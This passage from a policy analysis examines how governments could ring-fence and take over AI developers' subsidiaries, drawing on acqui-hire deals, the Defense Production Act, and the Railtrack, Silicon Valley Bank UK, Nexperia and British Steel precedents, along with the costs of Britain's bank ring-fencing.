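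The deals have grown larger. Meta's deal with Scale AI was the biggest when Newsio (2025) listed several of them. Nvidia has since paid more for the chip designer Groq, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes another Nvidia deal, with Poolside, which builds AI models.

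| Large company and start-up | Date | Reported terms | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | 70 employees, according to the American Action Forum; almost the whole staff, according to Hutchinson |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Investors recovered the $414 million they had put in | About two-thirds of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer and several other key employees |
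| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion, with a 49 per cent stake | The founder, Alexandr Wang, and others |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and some researchers |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | More than $900 million | The chief executive and other key employees |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion | The chief executive and some employees |
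| Nvidia and Poolside | 2026 | $6 billion for a licence, $1 billion for a stake | Job offers to 109 staff; the three founders stayed |

When large technology companies licensed a start-up's technology and hired its staff, the staff often mattered more than the technology. Google employees told The Wall Street Journal that they didn't know what Google would do with the technology from Character.AI. Hutchinson thinks the licence fee serves mainly to compensate investors who might otherwise sue. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to take legal action over the hiring. Nvidia valued Groq's technology at only $2.5 billion in its accounts and recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce along with much else, so the figure doesn't show what the staff alone were worth.

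A government could still have named Inflection in an order after March 2024, but it would have got a company without most of the people who had built its models. If Alphabet saw a takeover coming, it could do much the same to its own AI unit by moving the leaders to another division. A ring-fencing law would therefore have to treat a mass hiring as a transfer that needs the regulator's approval. American law doesn't treat mass hirings this way even in merger control, and Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal have complained to the antitrust authorities about it.

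But a team doesn't always move together. About a third of Adept's staff did not go to Amazon, and Poolside's founders turned down the usual exit. A takeover might likewise split the unit, leaving the government and the parent each with part of the team.

### Whether a seized developer would fall behind

jhallard's essay imagines what would happen if the government put increasing pressure on Anthropic. First it obtains an existing model, which is no longer among the best within three months. Then it orders the company to remove the model's refusals to do certain military work. The staff comply but take twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise.

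Investors then become alarmed, and the government has to guarantee the company's computing bills. In return, the government demands board seats and more classified work, which slow research further. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The scenario is invented, and it assumes that most of the staff dislike what the government is doing. They might feel differently about a takeover after a serious accident. Falling behind would matter less to some governments. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous model would need only enough people to shut it down safely, and jhallard accepts that some military uses need reliability more than the newest model.

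jhallard also raises the more serious challenge to the argument, that AI is taking over part of the research. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers cannot withstand pressure, but one with 15 executives supervising automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments know how to manage.

By late 2026 the developers had partly automated their research and engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Decrypt reported in October that AI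 wrote most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

These figures suggest that a seized unit could now lose many engineers and keep working, but could not lose the people who decide what to try next. Planning a training run that lasts months is also a far larger task than one that takes an afternoon. But if the OpenAI figure keeps rising at close to its recent rate, a manager appointed in 2028 would depend much less on the staff than one appointed today.

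The unit would then depend more on computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a unit with 1,000 researchers would use $2.4 million a day, so a parent that controlled the unit's chips could take away much of its workforce without hiring anyone. Automation would also help a parent that had kept the weights, because it would need fewer researchers to start again. It would help a government that wanted to run the unit too, but would make it harder for a government to stop a dangerous project.

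### Keeping people, or keeping them from the parent

Retention pay is the remedy with the clearest record in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, took it over and offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their salary. The bank kept running, and another bank, First Citizens, bought most of it about two weeks later. But HSBC soon hired more than 40 of the failed bank's bankers, and First Citizens sued. The extra pay may have helped keep staff through the most important weeks, but it did not ensure that they stayed with the new owner.

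Retention pay can also provoke a political backlash. The American government took a stake of nearly 80 per cent in the insurer AIG in 2008. The following March, AIG paid about $165 million to employees of the unit whose trades had almost destroyed it, saying it needed them to unwind those trades. The House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90 per cent, though the bill never became law, and some employees returned the money. Replacing $4 million of lost shares for each of 500 AI researchers would cost $2 billion. A law should set the amount and who pays before a crisis, and spread the payments over a couple of years.

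The unit could instead pay staff in its own shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This would remove the researcher's reason to return to Google before a takeover, but the shares might become worthless after one. The state could guarantee a minimum price for the shares, paid in instalments so that people didn't take the money and leave. British ring-fencing doesn't test this idea, because ring-fenced banks can still pay staff in the group's shares.

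Banking and defence have relied more on a dedicated workforce from the start. Barclays moved its staff months ahead and opened its ring-fenced bank on time. Foreign-owned defence contractors need approval to share staff with affiliates. These cases show that a company can separate its staff when it has time and a reason to cooperate. They don't show how many people would stay after a hostile takeover, and rivals were not offering bank clerks millions of dollars in 2018.

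A bar on rehiring would apply only to the parent, so researchers could still join any other developer. American antitrust authorities often impose a milder version when they order a company to sell a business, forbidding the seller to recruit the departing staff for a year or two. A bar would do little to keep the unit at the frontier, because people could leave for OpenAI. It would be more useful for preventing the parent from rebuilding a dangerous project. California's courts might not uphold a private promise not to rehire, so Congress would have to legislate. The bar would also have to cover companies that the parent funds, or the staff could regroup in a venture like Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop.

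The unit could find out in advance whose departure would hurt it most. Many banks make traders take two weeks off in a row, so that someone else has to run their books and any hidden problems come to light. An AI unit could require the same leave of its leading researchers, a few at a time and with no access to their messages, and record which projects stopped.

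## Whether a state can lawfully take one subsidiary, and what happened when states did

A government can't take over an AI unit without a law that lets it. Ring-fencing creates a company with its own name, board and assets that a government could seize, but it doesn't provide the legal power to do so. British authorities can take charge of a failing bank because Parliament gave them that power in 2009. Neither Parliament nor Congress has passed an equivalent law for AI.

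### What the Defense Production Act can compel

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted his department's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined what the Act would have allowed.

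Title I of the Act gives the president two powers. The first lets him require a company to fill the government's orders before anyone else's, which would give the government priority access to Anthropic's Claude models. Agencies use this power routinely. The second lets him make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. That wording is very broad, but presidents have barely used the second power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it goes.

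Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands the department might have made. One was for the same model without the contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could call this an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic could call it a product it had never offered. He thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The other demand was for Anthropic to retrain the model without its safety restrictions. That looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training choices as expression.

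Neither demand amounts to a takeover. A company under a Title I order keeps its owners, board and managers, but they can't refuse the work. The original Act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The Act is poorly suited to stopping a model, since its main purpose is to get things made.

A priority order might be more useful against the parent. Suppose Congress had separately authorized the government to take over Google DeepMind, and Google then said it had no chips to spare. The order could put the unit's computing needs ahead of those of Google's other customers. Google already rents out computing, so it could hardly object that the government was asking for a new product.

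The Act's latest extension ran only to September 2026, so a government that relies on it needs Congress to keep renewing it. Hegseth may not have needed to win in court, though. Refusing an order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest while it asked a judge to intervene, and Rozenshtein thought a believable threat might be enough. Anthropic still refused, and the department then designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

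### Why a president can't simply seize a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did so without relying on a statute. The companies' presidents were to stay on and run the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government returned the mills to the companies, and the workers went on strike.

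Later courts have relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing seizure as a remedy for strikes and decided against it, so Truman's position was weak. A president who seized an AI unit could argue that Congress has been silent. The company would reply that Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953 and has never restored it.

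Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, a conscription law passed in 1948, comes closer to a takeover power. It lets the president take possession of a plant, and run it, if the owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But the order must be for "articles or materials", and Congress was thinking of factories when it passed the law. The government would also get only the plant, which at Google might be a data centre that holds users' email.

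Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover, as it did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that fund American mortgages. In July 2008 it let a new regulator put them into conservatorship, in which the regulator takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders. The regulator did so that September. The owners kept their shares but lost control for well over fifteen years. A law for AI units would need to define what triggers a takeover, such as a regulator's finding that a model was seriously dangerous, and would preferably set a time limit. Writing the law for a class of companies would be safer than naming one, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a particular party by statute. ByteDance raised that objection to the law against TikTok, and an appeals court rejected it.

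### What British ministers can take

The Banking Act 2009 lets the Bank of England sell a failing bank without its owners' consent or move its business to a temporary "bridge" bank. The Treasury can also take the bank into temporary public ownership. The authorities can transfer the bank's shares or only parts of its business. These powers apply only when a bank is failing or likely to fail, and a similar test could exclude an AI unit that had trained a dangerous model but was highly profitable.

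The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers AI, but it only lets ministers act on deals. They can block or unwind a purchase that gives someone control of a sensitive business. The Act applies only to deals since November 2020, so it doesn't cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. A reorganisation inside a group can also count as a deal, although ministers have planned to exempt some of these. Ministers might therefore be able to impose conditions when a group sets up a ring-fenced subsidiary, but they couldn't transfer the subsidiary to the state.

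Parliament can fill such a gap quickly. Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, owned British Steel and moved to shut its blast furnaces. On 12 April 2025 Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, which let ministers direct how a steel company used its assets. Jingye still owned British Steel but complained, in a statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, that a law passed in six hours had taken away all its rights of control. A second law received royal assent on 15 July 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by the next day the government had nationalised the company to protect the country's steelmaking capacity. Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026) reports that ministers acted outside working hours and before laying the regulations in Parliament, and that one of them apologised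 to MPs for this.

The 2026 law addresses many of the problems a state would face in taking over an AI unit. The table draws on a summary of the bill as ministers introduced it, from the *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026) of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

| Problem in taking part of a group | What the steel bill provided |
|---|---|
| Another group company owns the key assets | Ministers can extend the transfer to a connected company if the public interest requires it |
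| The rest of the group stops supplying services | Former group companies must supply what the business needs, for reasonable payment |
| Suppliers or customers may cancel when control changes | Ministers can override those clauses, or suspend them for about seven working days |
| A contract forbids transfer without consent | The transfer takes effect anyway |
| Some of the property is abroad | The old owner must help to make the transfer effective under foreign law |
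| The owner strips the business beforehand | A court can make an order about transactions that harmed it |

Ministers could take the company's shares or any part of its property. UK Parliament lists two sets of regulations under the Act, and both concern a transfer of British Steel's property. A similar law for AI would not strictly need a ring-fence, because ministers could list the weights, chips and contracts they wanted and move them to a new state company.

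But officials can only list what they know about, and only Google knows which of its systems a training run depends on, so those systems would be harder to list than a blast furnace. The duty to keep supplying services would work like a contract, and the bill did not let ministers back up their transfer regulations with penalties or criminal offences, so a parent as rich as Alphabet might prefer to pay damages instead of supplying them. A court could also reverse a suspicious sale of patents much more easily than the copying of model weights. For these reasons, a ring-fence would still be valuable even to a government with a very strong takeover law.

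The steel bill also raised the question of mixed companies, since it applied to any business "consisting of or including" steelmaking. Lord Sharpe, a Conservative peer, wanted to limit it to predominantly steel companies, because a group with 1 per cent of its operations in steel might otherwise qualify. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that nobody could say whether "predominantly" referred to turnover, assets, employees or profit, and that companies could reorganise themselves to fail the test. He preferred the broad wording and a promise not to abuse it. Alphabet could also avoid a narrow test, because its AI unit is a small part of the workforce but central to almost every product. A ring-fence would settle in advance which businesses a takeover law covers, since the law could apply to fenced units.

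### Setting a price for a unit with no share price

The American Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually take this to mean the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a listed company, the share price is a good starting point, but nobody trades shares in Google DeepMind, so a court would have to estimate its value.

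The valuation would depend heavily on the method. A valuer who used only the balance sheet of DeepMind Technologies, the British company, would arrive at less than $1 billion. A comparison with OpenAI would give a figure hundreds of times higher, because the stake that OpenAI offered the government implies that the whole company is worth about $850 billion. But OpenAI has its own customers, while Google DeepMind reaches most of its users through Google.

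A valuer could also start from profits. A ring-fence would help here, because the unit would have accounts based on arm's-length prices. Suppose the unit takes in $30 billion a year from its parent and outside customers and spends $25 billion, leaving a profit of $5 billion. If buyers of similar companies pay 20 times annual profit, the unit is worth $100 billion.

The parent could manipulate this figure. If it agreed to pay the unit another $5 billion a year for its models, the unit's profit and valuation would both double. The higher fee would cost the group almost nothing while it owned both companies, but it would add $100 billion to the price of a takeover. Regulators normally worry that a parent will take too much money out of a ring-fenced company, but here they would also have to watch for overpayment.

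The government would owe much less, and perhaps nothing, if it only closed the unit down. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent wartime uses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In 1943 the government did take possession of coal mines, to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Court made it pay one owner for the losses that resulted. A government that banned a training run would argue that the gold mine ruling applied, but if it installed its own manager to run the unit, the coal mine ruling would apply.

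If the takeover were temporary, the government would normally owe something like rent, but it might owe more. When the army occupied a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner should also be paid for the customers it lost during the occupation. An AI unit could make a similar claim, for a very large sum, if its rivals released new models while it made no progress.

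In Britain, Parliament decides how to set compensation, within the limits of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows states wide latitude over nationalisation. Northern Rock's shareholders got nothing in 2008 because Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support and had already collapsed. The minister who announced British Steel's nationalisation said an independent valuer would decide the compensation and that it "could be nil". Westminster Brief reports that the House of Lords had amended the bill to make the valuer consider the site's environmental and safety liabilities. Within days, Jingye demanded compensation, according to ABC News' *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026).

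British Steel was losing money, and the government had already put in about £555 million to keep it running. A frontier AI unit may also lose money, but investors would pay a very high price for it. A British valuer could reach a low figure only by making an assumption like the one used for Northern Rock. For example, Parliament could tell the valuer to assume that the unit was not allowed to release a dangerous model. The owners would challenge that in court.

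### Whether the parent could claim for its other businesses

Google's search engine and office software would suffer if the government took the unit that supplies their models. Alphabet probably couldn't recover most of that loss under American law. The closest precedent is a 1923 case about Omnia, a company with a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year, and Omnia lost its profit. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. After a ring-fence, Google would be in much the same position as Omnia, with a contract for models that the unit could no longer supply.

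An exception applies when the government takes part of a single property. If it builds a road through a farm, it pays for the strip of land and for any fall in the value of the rest. Alphabet could argue that Google DeepMind and Search were parts of one property. That argument is more plausible for a division than for a fenced company with its own board, premises and contracts. A ring-fence might therefore reduce what the state has to pay, giving parent companies another reason to resist one.

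A foreign parent may also be able to take the government to international arbitration, because many countries have signed treaties that let foreign investors do so. Jingye says Britain owes it compensation under international law for "all of the group's losses" (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*). If an arbitrator agreed, Britain could owe well over the value of the British company. Britain has no such treaty with the United States, so Alphabet would probably have to use the British courts unless it held DeepMind through a third country.

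### Railtrack, 2001

Railtrack ran Britain's railway tracks, signals and largest stations after privatisation. The listed parent, Railtrack Group, owned Railtrack PLC, which held the operating licence and the network. The parent had other interests, including one in the new high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel.

In October 2000 a cracked rail caused a fatal derailment at Hatfield. The emergency repairs were expensive, and the company asked the government for more money. The transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused. On 7 October 2001 he asked the High Court to put the licensed subsidiary into railway administration, a procedure the Railways Act 1993 had created for licensed companies that couldn't pay their debts. As in ordinary administration, outside accountants run the insolvent business, but their first duty is to keep the railway open.

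The judge agreed the same day, and trains ran as usual on Monday. The administrators now controlled the company that already held the staff, contracts and track. The parent stayed outside the procedure and kept its own directors and money. It could not interfere with the trains, but it could negotiate the sale of its subsidiary. Ministers had first said that taxpayers would not compensate the shareholders. A year later Network Rail, a new company without shareholders, bought the subsidiary for £500 million, with help from a government grant. Shareholders eventually received around £2.60 a share, not far below the £2.80 at which trading had stopped.

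Almost 50,000 small shareholders sued, arguing that Byers had deliberately pushed the company into insolvency to avoid the cost of nationalising it properly. Byers admitted during the trial that he had given MPs an untrue answer about when the planning began, but the judge dismissed the claim in 2005 because the shareholders had not proved that Byers meant to harm them.

Railtrack is the best precedent for taking one subsidiary and leaving its parent alone. The takeover went smoothly for passengers, but it took a year and led to a long lawsuit before it was finished. The state had one advantage that it would lack with an AI unit, because Railtrack Group had no use for the railway's engineers or equipment without the railway.

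### Silicon Valley Bank UK, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, based in California, served technology companies and had a branch in London. A branch is part of the foreign bank itself. British regulators made the bank turn its growing branch into a subsidiary, which opened in August 2022 with its own capital and board. The subsidiary was far too small for the ring-fencing rules to apply.

The Californian bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. The British subsidiary was still solvent, but its customers were withdrawing their money, and that evening the Bank of England said it intended to close the subsidiary. Over the weekend, technology companies warned that they would not be able to pay their staff. The Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary, which had about £6.7 billion of deposits and £5.5 billion of loans, to HSBC for £1. The deal was ready before business opened on Monday.

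The London business had been a subsidiary for only seven months. If it had still been a branch, it would have gone into receivership under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation along with the rest of the bank, and the Bank of England would have had much less to sell. But this was an easy case, because the parent had collapsed and the American authorities who now ran it had no wish to sabotage a British bank. Customers wanted the takeover, and a large buyer was available.

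Britain's ring-fencing rules complicated the sale. The buyer was HSBC's ring-fenced bank, and the rules would have restricted what its new subsidiary could do, so the Treasury had to change the law for that one purchase. A law on AI takeovers would need a similar power to grant exemptions quickly, since nobody can predict which rules will interfere.

### Nexperia, from September 2025

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a listed Chinese company, owns it. Zhang Xuezheng controlled Wingtech and was also Nexperia's chief executive. Nexperia was legally a Dutch company with subsidiaries in several countries, but about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The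 plant cut up and packaged silicon wafers, largely from Europe.

American officials warned the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to fears that Zhang was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The order let the ministry block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, according to a correction to Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (2025).

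Some company officials had separately gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. In early October it suspended Zhang and took away Wingtech's voting rights, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). An administrator held the votes instead, and the court added a director to the board with the deciding vote. Wingtech was still the owner but could no longer give orders. In about a week, the court had created something like the American proxy agreement for defence contractors.

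China retaliated by blocking exports from the Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world ran short of chips. Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, calling this a constructive step. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court a week later, arguing that the judges had initially acted without hearing its side, according to Just Auto, a trade news site.

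When the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found that the company's Chinese operations had split from those in Europe and South-East Asia and that this had severely disrupted production, Just Auto reported. Each side then started to replace the other as a supplier. The Chinese business found new sources of wafers, and the Dutch headquarters added packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

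The two governments said in July that they should create a favourable environment for the companies to settle the dispute themselves (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The companies went to court instead. At Wingtech's request, judges in Dongguan froze about $300 million of assets (Yicai Global, 2026, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*). Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze covered stakes in Chinese subsidiaries and would not affect daily business. By early November, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, accusing them of building a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

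On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to drop two of its claims in China. In one of them, Wingtech demanded all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China.

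The court also let its appointed officials look for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake. According to Wingtech, the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The officials deny wanting to divide Nexperia, but they acknowledge that Wingtech and local managers have in effect already separated the Chinese subsidiaries. The Dutch intervention may have achieved its immediate aim of stopping Zhang from moving more technology abroad, but it has also left the headquarters without control of the plant that used to ship most of Nexperia's products.

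### Why the outcomes differed

All three businesses were separate legal entities, so legal separateness can't explain why two takeovers succeeded and the third split the company in two. Separateness was still necessary because the courts and the Bank of England needed a company to name, and the London bank would have been much harder to rescue a year earlier.

| | Railtrack | Silicon Valley Bank UK | Nexperia |
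|---|---|---|---|
| Power used | Administration procedure written for railways | Resolution powers written for banks | Emergency supply law and general company law |
| Who controlled operations | The subsidiary | Mainly the subsidiary | Dutch headquarters and Chinese managers, each in part |
| What the parent could do | Bargain over the price | Nothing, as it had failed | Run the Chinese plants separately, with support from Beijing |
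| Time to a new owner | A year | A weekend | None after 14 months |

Control of operations mattered more than legal ownership. Railtrack's administrators took charge of a company that already had the track and the signal boxes. Nexperia's headquarters legally owned the Dongguan plant, but the managers there sided with Wingtech, and a Dutch judge could not send anyone to replace them. The company split according to whom its local managers obeyed. A state taking over an AI unit would face the same problem at a data centre whose engineers work for the parent.

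The parents also differed in their ability to retaliate. Wingtech had its own managers in place, friendly courts and a government willing to stop exports. The other two parents were short of money or had already failed, and had little to gain from disruption. It is hard to learn much about AI from these two successes, because Alphabet is rich and would probably resist a takeover. Britain's nationalisation of British Steel is a slightly better guide, since Jingye was hostile and solvent enough to fight. But the furnaces are in England, and ministers had already controlled them for 15 months.

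An American government would have a great advantage over the Dutch because Alphabet's headquarters, executives and most of its wealth are within reach of American courts, which can jail people for defying an order. Fines alone might achieve little. The maximum fine in the Nexperia case was €300 million, and Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 averages more than that per day.

A British government that seized DeepMind would face the same problem as the Dutch. It could appoint new directors and replace managers in London, but an American company would still hold most of what it needed to run Gemini. Washington might respond as Beijing did, for example by restricting exports of AI chips to Britain. The Dutch dispute eased only when the American and Chinese presidents made a deal, and Britain could not count on anyone to make one for it. Ring-fencing DeepMind under British law would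 help only if it also put enough computers and a complete copy of the models in Britain before any dispute began.

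## What separation costs and whether fences last

A ring-fence costs money every year but is useful only if a state takes over the AI unit. Until then, owners and ministers will see reasons to weaken it. This happened with Britain's bank ring-fence, where officials forecast the costs, checked them later and then began to loosen the rules. In the United States, the rules for telephone affiliates lapsed within a decade, but a ring-fence around a Texas utility survived its parent's bankruptcy.

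### What the British fence cost

In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking expected its whole package of reforms, which included larger reserves against losses as well as the ring-fence, to cost the banks between £4 billion and £7 billion a year before tax. At least half of that came from ending the government's unwritten guarantee. The commission didn't count that part as a loss to the country, because taxpayers had been carrying the risk, and it put the cost to the economy at £1 billion to £3 billion a year.

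The commission compared the cost of its reforms with that of financial crises, which it estimated at an average of about £40 billion a year. If the reforms cost £1 billion, they would pay for themselves if they made crises one-fortieth less likely or less damaging. At £3 billion, the reduction would have to be about one-thirteenth. The commission warned that these calculations could show only rough orders of magnitude.

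Parliament had required a review after the fence took effect. The Independent Review's *Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading* (2022), often called the Skeoch review after its chair, Keith Skeoch, compared figures collected from the banks with the Treasury's forecasts.

| Cost of the fence | Treasury forecast | Banks' figures in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up, once | £0.5–3 billion | £2.9 billion |
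| Running, each year | £1.8–3.9 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Day-to-day operations only, each year | £0.4–1.2 billion | £0.5 billion |

Setting up the banks' ring-fence cost almost as much as the Treasury had feared, but running it cost less than the Treasury's lowest estimate. Most of the running cost came from lost business and from money the banks could no longer use freely, rather than from staff or computers. The banks, which had an obvious reason not to understate the costs, found many of them hard to separate from ordinary spending, so the panel called the totals indicative only.

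Operating the ring-fence costs about 2 per cent of what the ring-fenced banks spend on administration. If an AI unit spent $25 billion a year, 2 per cent would be $500 million, which Alphabet could easily afford. But the bank figure is probably a poor guide, because the banks had nothing like a chip fleet to divide. Separate fleets alone could cost billions.

### What the fence achieved

The panel concluded that the fence had helped make retail banking safer, although it was only one of several reforms. It found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the fence. If anything, they were too careful, and some stopped offering permitted services to avoid any risk of a breach. One small business lost access to a basic savings account because the law classed it as a financial institution.

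The panel was less convinced that the fence would help in a crisis. The commission had imagined saving the retail bank and letting the investment bank go bankrupt. By 2022 the Bank of England thought a major investment bank also provided services the economy couldn't do without, so bankruptcy was no longer a realistic option. The authorities would have to keep both sides running, using resolution powers that covered the whole group. An AI fence could become less useful in a crisis for the same reason if the public came to depend on the unit's models as much as on the parent's search engine.

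Lenders seem to consider ring-fenced banks safer. Erten, Neamțu and Thanassoulis (2026), in *The ring-fencing bonus*, studied the market in which banks borrow overnight against government bonds. The same lender often deals with several banks on the same day, so differences in the interest rate show which banks it considers safer. Ring-fenced banks borrowed at rates about 10 per cent below the median, so if the median was 0.50 per cent, they paid about 0.45 per cent. The discount grew during the Covid pandemic, and the investment banks outside the fence did not pay noticeably higher rates.

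HSBC and Barclays set up their ring-fenced banks in 2018, but the discount appeared only when the law took effect in January 2019, according to *Ringing the changes*, a Warwick Business School article by Thanassoulis and Erten. Lenders evidently didn't trust the groups to leave money in the retail bank during a crisis unless the law made them. Likewise, a voluntary fence around Google DeepMind, which Google could remove at any time, would probably convince nobody.

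The fence also changed ordinary lending. In *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (2021), Bank of England economists Chavaz and Elliott used records of individual mortgages and large company loans from 2010 to 2019. Banks had known since 2013 that the split was coming. A one-year loan made in January 2017 would be repaid before the split, while a four-year loan made that day would spend two years on the books of one of the new banks. By comparing such loans within the same bank, they could rule out most other explanations for the change in lending, including the Brexit vote.

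On average, deposits' share of funding rose by 18 percentage points in the retail banks and fell by 45 points in the investment banks. Mortgage rates fell by about 0.2 percentage points at banks where the deposit share rose by 22 points, saving a household £400 a year on a £200,000 loan. A bank whose deposit share fell by 11 points joined 15 per cent fewer of the large loans that groups of banks make to companies, and the loans it did make were 6 per cent smaller. The published version, *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (2026), adds that smaller lenders lost market share and moved into riskier mortgages.

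The Independent Review thought ring-fencing had a minor effect on mortgage prices at most, and HSBC told it that its own expansion in mortgages had nothing to do with ring-fencing. The Review's view can be consistent with the results of comparing loans that were more and less exposed to the split, because that comparison does not show how far the average mortgage rate moved.

Ring-fencing trapped banks' cheap deposits on one side of the fence, and that side grew. Computing power might have the same effect in an AI group. If the AI unit owned chips that it could not lend to the cloud business, it would probably use them to train more models. The fence could then make the unit bigger, even though it was meant to make the unit easier to control.

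France's fence was closer to an AI fence because it put the risky business inside. Banks that did a lot of trading had to move their speculative trading into separate subsidiaries. All of these have since closed, according to the review, because they were too small, too expensive to run and no longer had the deposit bank's good credit behind them. Alphabet is unlikely to close its AI unit, but it might let a fenced unit decline and restart the work outside the fence under another name.

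### How Britain loosened it

In February 2025 ministers raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion and exempted most banks that do little trading. In May 2026 HM Treasury announced a larger set of changes. It promised to review the threshold every three years, with a view to raising it, and to move much of the detail from legislation into the regulator's rulebook, where it is easier to change.

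The most important new permission would let a ring-fenced bank take on business that the fence now forbids, worth up to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Both the business and the assets would be weighted by risk, so a £100 million loan with a weight of 50 per cent would count as £50 million. The Treasury thinks the change could make £80 billion of finance available for businesses and infrastructure. It plans to make the regulations in 2027, after Parliament has passed a wider financial services bill.

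The government did refuse one request, from some banks that wanted to pass spare deposits to their investment banks without holding capital against the risk. Other banks worried that this would damage depositors' confidence, and the Treasury decided that it would make the two sides depend on each other for money, which the fence is supposed to prevent.

In July the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP10/26* (2026) proposed deleting all the rules on shared services, which are in Chapter 9 of the PRA's ring-fencing rules. The PRA says newer rules on continuity now serve much the same purpose. Under the newer rules, a bank must identify its critical services, sign contracts that keep them going if the group gets into trouble, and plan how it would move to another supplier. The Bank of England checks these arrangements. Unlike Chapter 9, the newer rules cover only critical services.

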